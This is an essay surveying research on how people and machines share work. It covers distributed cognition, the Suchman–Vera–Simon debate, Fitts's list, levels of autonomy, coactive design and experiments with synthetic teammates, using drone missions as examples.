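In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how an airliner's crew keep track of their speeds as they slow down to land. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so the lowest safe speed grows with the square root of the aircraft's weight. An airliner that is 10 per cent heavier than usual has to fly about 5 per cent faster, for example at 136 knots instead of 130. Pilots can fly more slowly if they extend the flaps and slats on the wings, but they must do this in stages, starting each one before the aircraft gets too slow for the previous one. They therefore need to know several speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight at each landing.

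Before the approach, the crew work out the landing weight and look in a booklet for the card that lists the speeds for that weight. They put the card where both pilots can see it, then slide small markers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their airspeed dials to the listed speeds. During the descent, the pilot who is flying watches the needle approach a marker and calls for the next flap setting. The crew do not have to memorise the speeds, because seeing how close the needle is to a marker replaces much of the work of remembering them.

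Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. No pilot needs to hold them all in mind, and knowing everything about the pilots' own memories would not explain how the crew get them right. His study is an example of distributed cognition, which treats thinking as something that a group of people and their tools do together. He takes the cockpit as his unit of analysis and follows a piece of information as it passes from the booklet to the card, the dial and a spoken call.

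For Hutchins, a system remembers if it keeps information and makes it available when somebody needs it. One can object that a plastic marker remembers nothing, just as Arkin's robot feels no guilt when a number rises, but Hutchins's use of the word leads to testable predictions. If one pilot sets a marker wrongly, comparing the two dials should reveal the mistake. But if the crew start from the wrong weight, the dials will agree and both be wrong, because the pilots copied the same card. Studying either pilot's memory alone would not reveal that weakness.

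Suchman treats the people and the machine as separate parties and compares what each can perceive. In *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (Gross and Suchman, 2021), she says that she was never directly engaged with cognition in the way Hutchins was, and that she thought about people and machines "much more relationally". Hutchins's method would treat the two users and the copier as one system, in which the users' knowledge that there were more pages never reached the program. That is accurate, but it makes the failure sound like a simple failure to pass on information. Suchman's columns show that nobody noticed the failure because each new display looked to the users like an answer.

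The cockpit also shows that a shared task can go well when the device understands nothing. The markers have even less access to the pilots' situation than the copier had to its users'. They cause little confusion because they stay where the pilots put them and do not appear to reply, whereas the copier's users interpreted its displays as replies.

### Can symbols represent a situation?

Suchman's book became one of the main texts of a loose movement in AI that doubted whether intelligence consists of manipulating internal symbols. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended the symbolic approach. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of AI, and Alonso Vera was his colleague at Carnegie Mellon University. Suchman and others had commented on their drafts.

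Vera and Simon define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and use to stand for something. When a cat comes into view, the system forms the symbol CAT, which gives it access to whatever it has stored about cats. Another symbol can stand for the act of stroking one. The system can plan first, go straight from CAT to stroking, or alternate between looking, thinking and acting. Its symbols need not be words, and it need not be conscious of them. Vera and Simon therefore see no conflict between symbols and situated action, and say that the machines usually cited as examples of situated action are themselves thoroughly symbolic. They also strongly support studying how people actually use computers.

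On this view, the copier's use of symbols was sound, but it lacked sensors and knowledge. If its designers had given it a microphone and a way to represent "the user thinks the pages go in singly", it could have corrected her.

Vera and Simon also criticise a more extreme view, which they attribute to some members of the movement, that internal states have no effect on behaviour because the situation fully determines it. Suchman did not argue this in 1985. She wrote that the resources people use to interpret one another are "not only cognitive, but interactional", which is compatible with thoughts affecting behaviour.

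Suchman (1993) replied in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, published in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. She had already responded to the general objection in her thesis, where she argued that designers give a machine a description of the situation instead of access to the situation itself, and have to choose in advance what to describe. Nobody can list beforehand everything that might turn out to matter. In the photocopier case, it mattered that the users had probably learned on older machines, which no sensor on the photocopier could have detected. The radar-hunting munition has the same limitation, since its signal library describes the radars that people expected it to meet.

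Vera and Simon would deny that the description has to stay fixed. They complain that critics ignore programs that keep revising their account of a problem as they work on it. They have a point, and part of the dispute is therefore an empirical question about how widely a program can revise its account. But they define a symbol so broadly that their conclusion is less informative. By their definition, the copier's program, with its stored rules about covers and trays, was a symbol system too. Even if symbols can represent a situation, a particular set of symbols may not represent it well enough to act on.

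Clancey (1993), another critic of Vera and Simon, accused them of a category error in his reply, *Situated Action*. People write and read symbols such as maps and lists, and he saw no reason to assume that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing. For example, the fact that a traveller can point to a road on a map does not show that her brain finds the way by consulting something similar.

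### Machines that listen and look

Suchman said in the 2021 interview that she kept watching AI and robotics for anything that would radically change her argument, and that "so far nothing has". The same year, in her afterword to *Talk with Machines, Redux*, she wrote that there had been little progress towards machines capable of social interaction. Both statements predate ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Today's assistants can take in speech, text and camera images. Her recordings were made before such assistants existed, so what follows is a thought experiment about what would happen to her four columns if one ran the copier.

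Much of what Suchman put in the first column would now move to the second. An assistant with a microphone would pick up the question "So it made four of the first?" and could reply that the other pages should go in together. A camera might show that somebody had closed the whole unit instead of the cover inside it. Users could also explain that they had already made their loose copies, which they had no way to tell the old machine. Current language models can usually handle remarks like these. The problem that Suchman called unsolved therefore looks largely solved for help with an office machine, at least when the assistant receives audio and video of the users.

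Even typed conversation would probably have helped. Suchman describes research by Burke in which instructors told apprentices how to assemble a toy water pump, some face to face and others by telephone, on tape or in writing. The apprentice's ability to respond mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. Instructors who could not see or hear the apprentice tended to explain too much, apparently trying to prevent every possible mistake. Instructors working face to face started with a brief description and added to it if the apprentice seemed to be in trouble.

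The assistant would still miss some of a user's reactions. A camera pointed at the copier would not show her frowning at the paper in her hand, and an assistant that waits for a complete question would not detect that she had failed to nod. In ordinary conversation, listeners affect what a speaker says while she is still speaking. A lecturer who sees puzzled faces may explain a point again before anyone raises a hand. Some voice assistants allow part of this exchange by letting users interrupt them, but a confused person does not always interrupt.

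A conversational machine can also make mistakes that the old copier could not. The copier never received the words "four of the first", so it could not misunderstand them. An assistant might take "the first" to mean the first set of copies and confirm that all was well. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, thought such a program could support real conversation only if it revealed its misunderstandings. A language model can ask what the user means, but if it guesses wrong, its fluent answer may hide the misunderstanding better than the copier's screen did.

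Conversation analysts check for understanding by studying recordings of talk. They look at how people take turns, show understanding and repair trouble, and they treat what each person does next as evidence of how she took the previous remark. A researcher could study an assistant in the same way, by checking whether the user's next action fits what the assistant meant, and whether either of them notices if it does not. This is a better test than asking the user afterwards whether she felt understood, since Garfinkel's students might well have said yes.

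Suchman's fourth column, which gave the designers' reason for each display, would be the hardest to fill in for a language model. In 1985 she could fill it in because the designers had written a rule for each display. Nobody writes a rule for each sentence a language model produces, and the model's own explanation may not give the real reason. An analyst today would have a fuller record of what passed between the user and the machine, but would often have to leave the machine's side of the transcript partly blank.

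## Can work be divided between people and machines by levels of autonomy?

The designers of the photocopier Suchman studied decided in advance which steps the machine would perform and which people would perform. Engineers call such decisions function allocation. Research on the subject began in 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on air traffic control that compared what people and machines did well.

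### Fitts's list

The comparison took the form of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint. Slightly shortened, they are:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
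| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who took the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and give people the rest. But Fitts and his co-authors wrote about "present-day machines", admitted that they could not foresee later ones, and mentioned that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* notes that critics sometimes call the list outdated. Machines are now clearly better at some things the list credited to people, such as storing information, since a cheap disk holds more text than anyone could memorise.

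De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of which functions people automate. In their reading, its main rule is that people automate a function once a machine does it better than they do. This rule can hold even if the better party changes for every function on the list. It is less useful to someone designing a new system, who must first find out whether people or machines are better at each function.

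Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised the more serious objection that using a computer's strength to make up for a human weakness also creates new strengths and weaknesses. Suppose an analyst who used to search hours of drone video for vehicles now checks the boxes that a program draws around likely ones. She will probably miss fewer vehicles through tiredness, but she may stop looking outside the boxes.

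### Ten levels for undersea robots

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles. They described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow.
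4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
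10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, however, the computer's share of the work stays the same, and only what the person is told about it changes. An engineer could move a machine from level 9 to level 7 by making it print a record of everything it did. The scale therefore combines the computer's authority and the person's information in a single ranking.

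Sheridan and Verplank, who invented the scale of autonomy levels, did not urge engineers to aim for higher levels. They thought completely autonomous robots for one-of-a-kind undersea tasks were beyond the engineering of the day, and recommended adding modest computer aids to remotely controlled machines while leaving higher-level planning and decisions to people.

### One mission, four functions

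*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later replaced the single scale with four, one each for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Designers choose a level of automation for each function, then consider how that choice affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, skills and readiness to trust the machine too much. They next consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

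Suppose an unarmed drone searches a valley road for a mobile radar. A pilot and a camera operator sit in a ground station, and an analyst elsewhere watches the video. The levels below are invented. The ten-level scale was designed for decisions, so the other three levels are only rough equivalents.

| Function | Task on this mission | Who does it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Pointing the camera along the road | Software, which logs the camera angles for anyone who asks | 8 |
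| Analysing information | Picking out vehicles that could carry a radar | Software, which sends the analyst a list | 7 |
| Deciding | Choosing which vehicle to inspect closely | The crew, unaided | 1 |
| Acting | Flying to the vehicle and circling it | The autopilot, whose course the crew can call up | 8 |

The average is 6, but nothing on this drone works at level 6, where a machine selects an action and gives a person time to stop it. A second drone might score 3, 3, 9 and 9, which also averages 6. Its crew point the camera and identify the vehicles with a little help from software, but the software decides which vehicle to follow and flies there, perhaps without telling them. A commander who wants people to choose where the drone goes should accept the first drone and reject the second. Quoting each drone's highest level would not help much either, because those levels, 8 and 9, are so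 close.

Rating a drone with four numbers still leaves out how its level varies from one decision to another. If the radio link fails, the first drone's autopilot turns for home without anyone's approval, and the crew find out afterwards. The drone is at level 7 or higher for that decision, although it was at level 1 for choosing a vehicle a minute earlier.

### High responsibility and little to do

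In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what automation does to the people who remain. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and also expect them to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

People are badly suited to monitoring automatic systems and taking over when they fail. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators who seldom control the system by hand also lose their skill, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment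 in training, because their operators get so little practice.

Others noticed the same thing. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do, and de Winter and Dodou find some of Bainbridge's ironies already in the Fitts report. Buyers have been slow to learn this. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018), Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues still had to argue against the beliefs that automation reduces the need for staff, training and error correction, and pointed out that operators must also monitor the machine.

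In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by "degree of automation", which rises when software does more of one function or moves on to a later one, for example from analysis to decision. When the automation worked, a higher degree of it was associated with better performance and, less clearly, with lower workload. When it failed, people who had been using more automation performed worse. Higher degrees of automation were also associated with poorer awareness of the situation.

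The harm seemed most likely once software helped people choose an action as well as analyse information. On the reconnaissance mission, this is the step from marking possible radar vehicles to recommending which one to inspect. Onnasch and colleagues combined the results by statistical significance, so their analysis supports the direction of these effects but gives little idea of their size.

Whether the trade is worth making depends partly on how often the software is wrong. Suppose its recommendations save the crew 4 minutes when they are right and delay them by 36 minutes when they are wrong, because the crew notice the error late. If a share *p* of the recommendations is wrong, the crew save time on average when 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 36*p*, which means that fewer than one in ten is wrong. This calculation is useful only where the main concern is time. If noticing an error late could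 lead to the loss of the drone or to someone reporting a hospital's generator lorry as a radar, an average saving of time does not justify the trade.

In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. In 2019 they reported that the expected trade-off did not appear in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues answered that the study had no measure of routine performance and perhaps too little statistical power, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off. These criticisms weaken the study's case against the trade-off, but evidence that the trade-off holds among experienced crews is still missing.

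In a 2021 study by Monica Tatasciore and colleagues, people classified nearby vessels in a simulated submarine task. Software that carried out the classifications lowered workload without making people worse at their other tasks. But when it began to make mistakes, its users were less likely to notice than people whose software only made recommendations. People given recommendations still had to act on each one, which may be why more of them caught the errors.

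### The Pentagon's advisers give up on levels

By 2012 the US armed forces were spending considerable time and money on defining levels of autonomy and turning them into plans for future vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by a task force of outside advisers, recommended that they stop. It traced most of these plans to popularised versions of Sheridan's early work. Sheridan meant to describe how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment, but the services had turned his terms into a series of milestones.

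The task force argued that a vehicle performs many functions at once and can share each of them with people differently, so no single level of autonomy describes it for a whole mission. It also thought that milestones drew engineers' attention to the computer and away from the displays and controls that operators needed. In its view, this produced brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions and break down outside them, and the services had to use people to make up for the designs' shortcomings.

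It reports that planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support one combat air patrol. Data from the Predator drone required 30 per cent more analysts, though only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. These figures show how much labour an unmanned aircraft can need, but not that thinking in levels caused the problem, since rapid wartime growth could have produced much of it anyway.

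The task force proposed looking at a design in three ways. The first covers the people at each rank, from the crew to the mission commander. The second covers the mission over time, because a drone may take off automatically but need people's help to search. The third covers trade-offs. For instance, the most efficient search route assumes that the radar is near the road, and a program that follows that route closely may not detect that the assumption is wrong.

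Unlike Suchman and Weber, the Board wanted more automation, and it complained that the services underused proven functions such as automatic landing. But like them, it advised against treating autonomy as "an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation". Their similar conclusions suggest that this view of autonomy does not depend on wanting to stop such weapons.

The Board's own statements are less careful in places. It says that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree, but this is true of a munition without a data link only if setting its limits before launch counts as supervision. It also describes autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to extensive delegation, which removes the separate levels but still treats autonomy as a single dimension.

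Some writers still described autonomy as a series of steps despite the advice. A 2014 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine discussed the Board's study, yet called the Predator and Reaper "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems". *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeated the three-part framework to an industry audience, but its title still suggested progress along a route.

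### Myths of full autonomy

Jeffrey Bradshaw and his co-authors wrote in support of the Board. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reject the following beliefs:

1. Autonomy has a single dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development plans.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
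5. Full autonomy would remove the need for people and machines to collaborate.
6. Machines simply replace or multiply human abilities.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

NASA's early Mars rovers illustrate the first myth. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers directed them closely. The rovers were fairly self-sufficient but had little freedom from outside control. Rating their autonomy with a single number would mean averaging these two qualities or ignoring one.

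Against the sixth myth, Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", according to which people use any improvement to demand more or faster work. If automatic searching frees half of a drone crew's time, their commander may give them a second valley to search. The growth from 20 patrols to 85 fits this pattern, but the example comes from the Board's report, which the article quotes at length, so the two documents are not independent evidence. The seventh myth is also easy to attack, because few engineers claim that full autonomy is always desirable, and Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement makes sense in some factory jobs.

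David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, reached similar conclusions from the history of aircraft, spacecraft and undersea vehicles. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he calls full autonomy a myth, along with the idea that machines progress steadily from crewed to remote to autonomous. Apollo's computer could in principle have landed the lunar module automatically, but on all six landings the commander took over part of the steering near the surface. Mindell argues that automated machines still depend on people's decisions, some of which designers and programmers make earlier and elsewhere.

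If "full autonomy" means that people had no part in the outcome, his claim is true of every machine, as is Suchman's claim that no machine acts outside relations with humans. If it means that nobody has to intervene during a particular job, the radar-hunting munition is already fully autonomous. A buyer who asks whether a drone is fully autonomous probably means it in the second sense.

### Designing for interdependence

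If designers stop asking how autonomous a machine is, they need another way to decide what to build. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) ask how the parties to a task rely on one another. Reliance is "hard" when one party cannot do its part without help, and "soft" when help would only make the work faster or more dependable. Relying on another party can also create new needs. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

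Designers first break the job into subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and resources each one requires. For each subtask, they then judge how well each party could perform it and how much the others could help, and they record these judgements as colours. In the performer's column, green means able, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. In a helper's column, green means that help would improve efficiency, yellow that it would improve reliability, orange that it is required, and red that it is not possible.

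Each relationship the designers choose to support leads to requirements of three kinds. The parties must be able to observe what matters about each other's state, predict each other's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct each other when necessary. On the reconnaissance mission, with software as the performer, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Subtask | Software | People's help | What the design must provide |
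|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the search route | Able (green) | More efficient (green) | The crew can see the route and redraw it |
| Pick out possible radar vehicles | Not fully reliable (yellow) | More reliable (yellow) | The analyst can see the whole picture, reject marks and add her own |
| Tell a radar from a decoy | Not enough ability (orange) | Required (orange) | The software always refers doubtful cases to the analyst, who can ask for another angle |
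| Return home if the link fails | Able (green) | Impossible (red) | The crew know in advance when the drone will turn back and by what route |

In the last row, the crew can neither observe nor direct the drone while the link is down, so they can keep other aircraft out of its way only if they can predict where it will go. This row would get a high score for autonomy, and a designer who saw only the score might overlook the crew's need to predict the drone's path.

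The designers would then repeat the exercise with people performing the tasks and software helping. The analyst might search the video herself while a program lists what has changed since yesterday's flight. Supporting both arrangements takes more work, but it lets the crew switch when the program does badly, for instance after snow has covered the road. Every new feature also changes what people do, so the designers have to revise the table as they build.

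Johnson and colleagues used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Its tasks included picking up a hose, attaching it to a tap and turning a valve. DARPA restricted communication to encourage autonomous solutions, but Johnson and colleagues' team accepted a penalty for communicating more. They came first with 52 points, against 39 for the runners-up.

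They had first tried to automate the whole grasp of the hose by replaying a recorded sequence, but the robot could not check its own grip and the method kept failing. They then let the operator watch, pause and correct each step. They used 50 such sequences in the five hose runs, and only half ran without intervention. The operator recovered from all eight failures.

The operator gave 99 per cent of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and only 1 per cent by moving single joints. The team says it would have failed three of the five runs without the single-joint commands. A designer who looked only at how often each control was used might well have removed the single-joint control.

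The contest was not a controlled test of the method, because the winning team had also worked hard to make the robot walk reliably and may simply have had better programmers. The team's members invented coactive design and wrote the account of its success. They concede in that account that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The record of failures and recoveries is better evidence than the final score, because it shows how particular kinds of support affected the work.

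### Why levels survive

An analysis of this kind takes far longer to make and read than a number from one to ten. De Winter and Dodou say Fitts's list has lasted partly because it is simple and broad, and note that more detailed methods often apply only to narrow cases or need complicated calculations. The same advantages help explain why people still use levels. Car makers and regulators, for instance, use a standard scale from 0 to 5 to describe who has to drive or supervise. Researchers need some ordering too, since Onnasch and colleagues could not have compared 18 experiments without ranking their conditions by degree of automation.

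Scales for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, have adapted the idea of levels of autonomy. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed separate scales for how well an AI system performs and how much autonomy its users give it. In 2025 Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so developers could still make a very capable agent wait for approval.

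Naming the user's role is an improvement because it tells people what they will have to do. But a single role, like a single level of autonomy, can't describe an agent that needs permission for some actions and not others. A programming agent may edit files freely but need permission to delete a database, so its user observes the first action and approves the second. A company could instead publish a level for each kind of action and the conditions under which it applies. This would take more space on a product page, but a customer could check it before giving the agent access to the database.

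## Is the machine a teammate, a tool or something else?

Engineers who stop ranking machines by level often describe them as members of a team. Human-machine teaming, which many researchers call human-autonomy teaming, means designing and using machines as partners in a shared task. Researchers disagree about what a machine would have to do to count as a partner, and some think comparing machines to teammates does more harm than good.

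### Ten conditions for a team player

When two people carry a sofa downstairs, the one who needs to rest says so before she lets go. They may never have discussed that rule, but each relies on it. In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, pointed out that the agreement behind most joint activity is tacit in this way, and that partners use subtle signals to show whether they are continuing. They called the agreement a Basic Compact. A machine that was a team player would have to:

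1. keep to the agreement and help to repair misunderstandings
2. form a picture of what its partners intend and are doing
3. be predictable to its partners, and able to predict them
4. take direction
5. make its own state and intentions obvious
6. notice and interpret its partners' signals
7. negotiate goals when circumstances change
8. plan in a way that lets its partners take part
9. help to direct attention to what matters
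10. help to keep down the effort of coordinating

A drone that has lost its radio link can still be predictable, but it can't negotiate until the link returns. The conditions can also conflict, since a drone that finds a better route in bad weather is more useful but harder to predict.

An engineer could test most of these conditions by watching what the machine does. The first is harder to test because it requires an agreement, and people who make an agreement can complain when someone breaks it and expect an answer. Klein and colleagues accepted that no automation foreseeable at the time could take part in such an agreement as fully as people do. Some of the same researchers later developed coactive design. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues put interdependence at the centre of that approach.

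Thomas O'Neill and colleagues used a less demanding definition in a 2022 review of 76 empirical articles. They defined a human-autonomy team as people and at least one autonomous agent who depend on one another in pursuing a common goal. The agent must have its own role and at least partial autonomy, which they defined as level 5 or above on a ten-level scale, even though the field had partly abandoned such levels. They wanted more research on the mechanisms that connect a team's make-up to its results.

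A committee of the US National Academies, which studied the subject for the Air Force, released a list of 57 research objectives at the end of 2021. The committee wanted better ways to measure how a whole team performs and to train people alongside AI. It also asked how people can keep an accurate picture of a system that keeps learning while they use it. The committee was willing to call AI a teammate but held that people should keep authority over it.

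### A program in the pilot's seat

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, tested a program in a job that a person would normally do. Crews of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, had already described the experiment in detail for the US Navy. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the aircraft and a photographer operated the camera. They communicated only by typed messages. At each target, the navigator had to give the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

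Of the thirty crews, ten had a program as their pilot, ten had a novice, and ten had a trained experimenter who asked for information and passed it on at scripted moments. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The US Air Force's research laboratory had built the program on ACT-R, a computer model of human thought, with 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The program still could not interpret much of what people typed, so the researchers gave its crewmates templates for their messages.

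A crew started each mission with 1,000 points and lost some for alarms, missed targets and slow photography. Two experimenters also rated the crew's teamwork at each target from 1 to 5, though they agreed with each other only moderately. The averages were:

| | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
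| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated teamwork | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Updates on one's own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

McNeese and colleagues conclude that crews with the program did as well over a whole mission as crews of novices, but handled each target less efficiently. With ten crews of each kind, the 44-point difference in their mission scores could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was also probably too small to detect a real difference of that size.

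In four of the 50 missions, the program stopped responding to its crewmates, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. If the estimates were close to the program crews' average of 293, counting the four missions as zero would lower that average to about 270, still above the novices' score. But the failure rate of about one mission in twelve would matter to anyone choosing a pilot. Crews with the program also did worse in their last mission than in their first.

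Flying was apparently not the program's main difficulty. In 120 trial runs with simple programs as crewmates, it had averaged 889 points, more than the human novices scored. With people it averaged 608. The missions in which it fell silent may explain part of that drop, but its handling of messages probably contributed too.

Cooke and colleagues say that crews with the program relied more on "pulling" information (asking for it) than on "pushing" it (offering it). These crews did send fewer updates and repeat more requests, but they asked about one another's status less often than the novice crews did, 5.5 times compared with 14.2 in the first mission. By the fifth mission, the novice crews' status questions had fallen to 7.4, while those of the crews with the program had hardly changed. I think the figures show that crews with the program talked less about what they were doing and did not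 develop new habits, not that they asked for more information.

The experimenter's crews did best. Their odds of dealing with a surprise, such as a new target, were about four times those of the novice crews. Practice at flying must have helped, but the experimenter also followed a script for when to ask for information and when to give it. A programmer could build much of such a script into a machine without giving it anything like a human mind, so some of the benefits of a good teammate may be fairly easy to obtain.

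### A person described as a program

In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, every pilot was a person in another room, but the researchers told ten of the 20 crews that their pilot was synthetic. These crews performed about as well as the others, with average scores of 256 and 259. Their navigators and photographers rated the pilot more highly than those in the other crews, and were keener to work with the same pilot again.

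They also made more suggestions to their crewmates, 696 in total compared with 511. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a greater need for control when people work with automation, but the average number per crew did not differ reliably. When they were asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 per cent said yes, although the question may have given them the idea.

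The higher ratings may mean that people judge programs by a lower standard. At the time, a program could impress people just by holding a typed conversation, which they would expect of any person. If people do apply a lower standard, a favourable rating of a machine teammate does not show that the machine was as good as a person.

In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), a hidden person played the part of the autonomous agent. Low-performing teams trusted the agent less than other teams did. Distrust may have hurt their performance, but doing badly may also have made them trust the agent less.

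### Language models as colleagues

The synthetic pilot's message templates now look dated, since a current language model would understand nearly anything a navigator typed. Two well-known experiments from 2025 tested newer AI on office work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Pairs without AI produced work 0.24 standard deviations better than that of people working alone without AI. The improvement over the same baseline was 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI. Individuals with AI therefore did at least as well as pairs without it.

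Harang Ju and Sinan Aral paired people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. The human-AI pairs wrote better text, but the human pairs produced better images.

These AI systems did far better than the synthetic pilot, but on tasks that are easier to share. The professionals at Procter & Gamble could ignore a bad idea, and they didn't have to get a message to a crewmate before an aircraft passed its target. The AI provided some of what a colleague provides, but it didn't have to warn anyone that it was about to stop or judge when an interruption was worthwhile.

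### Objections to the word

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned the team model in a 2007 article, *Can robots be teammates?* They argued that good human teammates share goals and an understanding of the task, put the group's needs before their own, and trust one another. Robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so Groom and Nass expected people to find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They preferred to design robots that complement people.

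Some of these requirements matter less for a machine. A robot has no needs of its own, so it can't put the group's needs before them, but it also won't put itself first. Shared understanding of the task matters more, as the crews with the synthetic pilot found.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word "teammate" misleads designers. Those who try to build a teammate may focus on imitating people and neglect what computers do better, such as searching huge collections of data or using sensors that no human has. He prefers to speak of powerful tools and appliances, and he wants responsibility to stay clearly with people. He also argues that more automation need not mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings.

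Many of Klein and colleagues' conditions also apply to a tool in Shneiderman's sense, since a drone that works unattended should be predictable, take direction and show its state whatever people call it. The two views differ more over negotiating goals. Someone who wants a teammate may want the drone to object when its task seems to have become pointless, while someone who wants a tool may want it only to report what has changed and let the crew decide.

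For *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at an industrial research laboratory who were building systems for "human-AI collaboration". The engineers most often assumed that working with AI would resemble working with a person, but seldom explained how. Some drew diagrams in which person and machine take turns sending and receiving information. The engineers also wanted interaction to feel "natural", by which they mostly meant that it should not interrupt the user's work.

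Watkins and colleagues compared this talk with what social scientists have found about human interaction. People often don't know in advance where an exchange will lead. They follow rules that depend on the setting, and they signal when the setting changes, as a speaker does by asking for questions. They rephrase things for one another, and they trust one another but can still act on their doubts. Interrupting and repairing misunderstandings are a normal part of interaction, so an interaction without interruptions would be less natural.

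The same researchers spent two years developing an AI assistant for factory work. Once they asked a worker, who had already demonstrated his job to the cameras many times, to show the camera a bearing. He hesitated and asked whether they didn't already know what one looked like. He had no way of knowing that they had started to train a different kind of model, which needed pictures of objects rather than tasks. Another time, workers who were asked to clear the camera's view kept moving things the wrong way until the team marked the view on the workbench with tape.

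In both cases the developers noticed the trouble and repaired it. Watkins and colleagues present these as lessons for better collaboration with AI, and the explanations they added to the screen reduced confusion. But until a system can detect such trouble itself, people will do much of the work that makes it look collaborative.

### What armed forces mean by teaming

Military documents use "teaming" for everything from a shared video picture to an artificial colleague. In its unmanned systems roadmap for 2017 to 2042, the Pentagon called collaboration between people and machines the ultimate objective and expected machines to become valued teammates. The British defence ministry's 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming puts less emphasis on the machine's status and describes combining people, AI and robots in whatever way will outperform an opponent.

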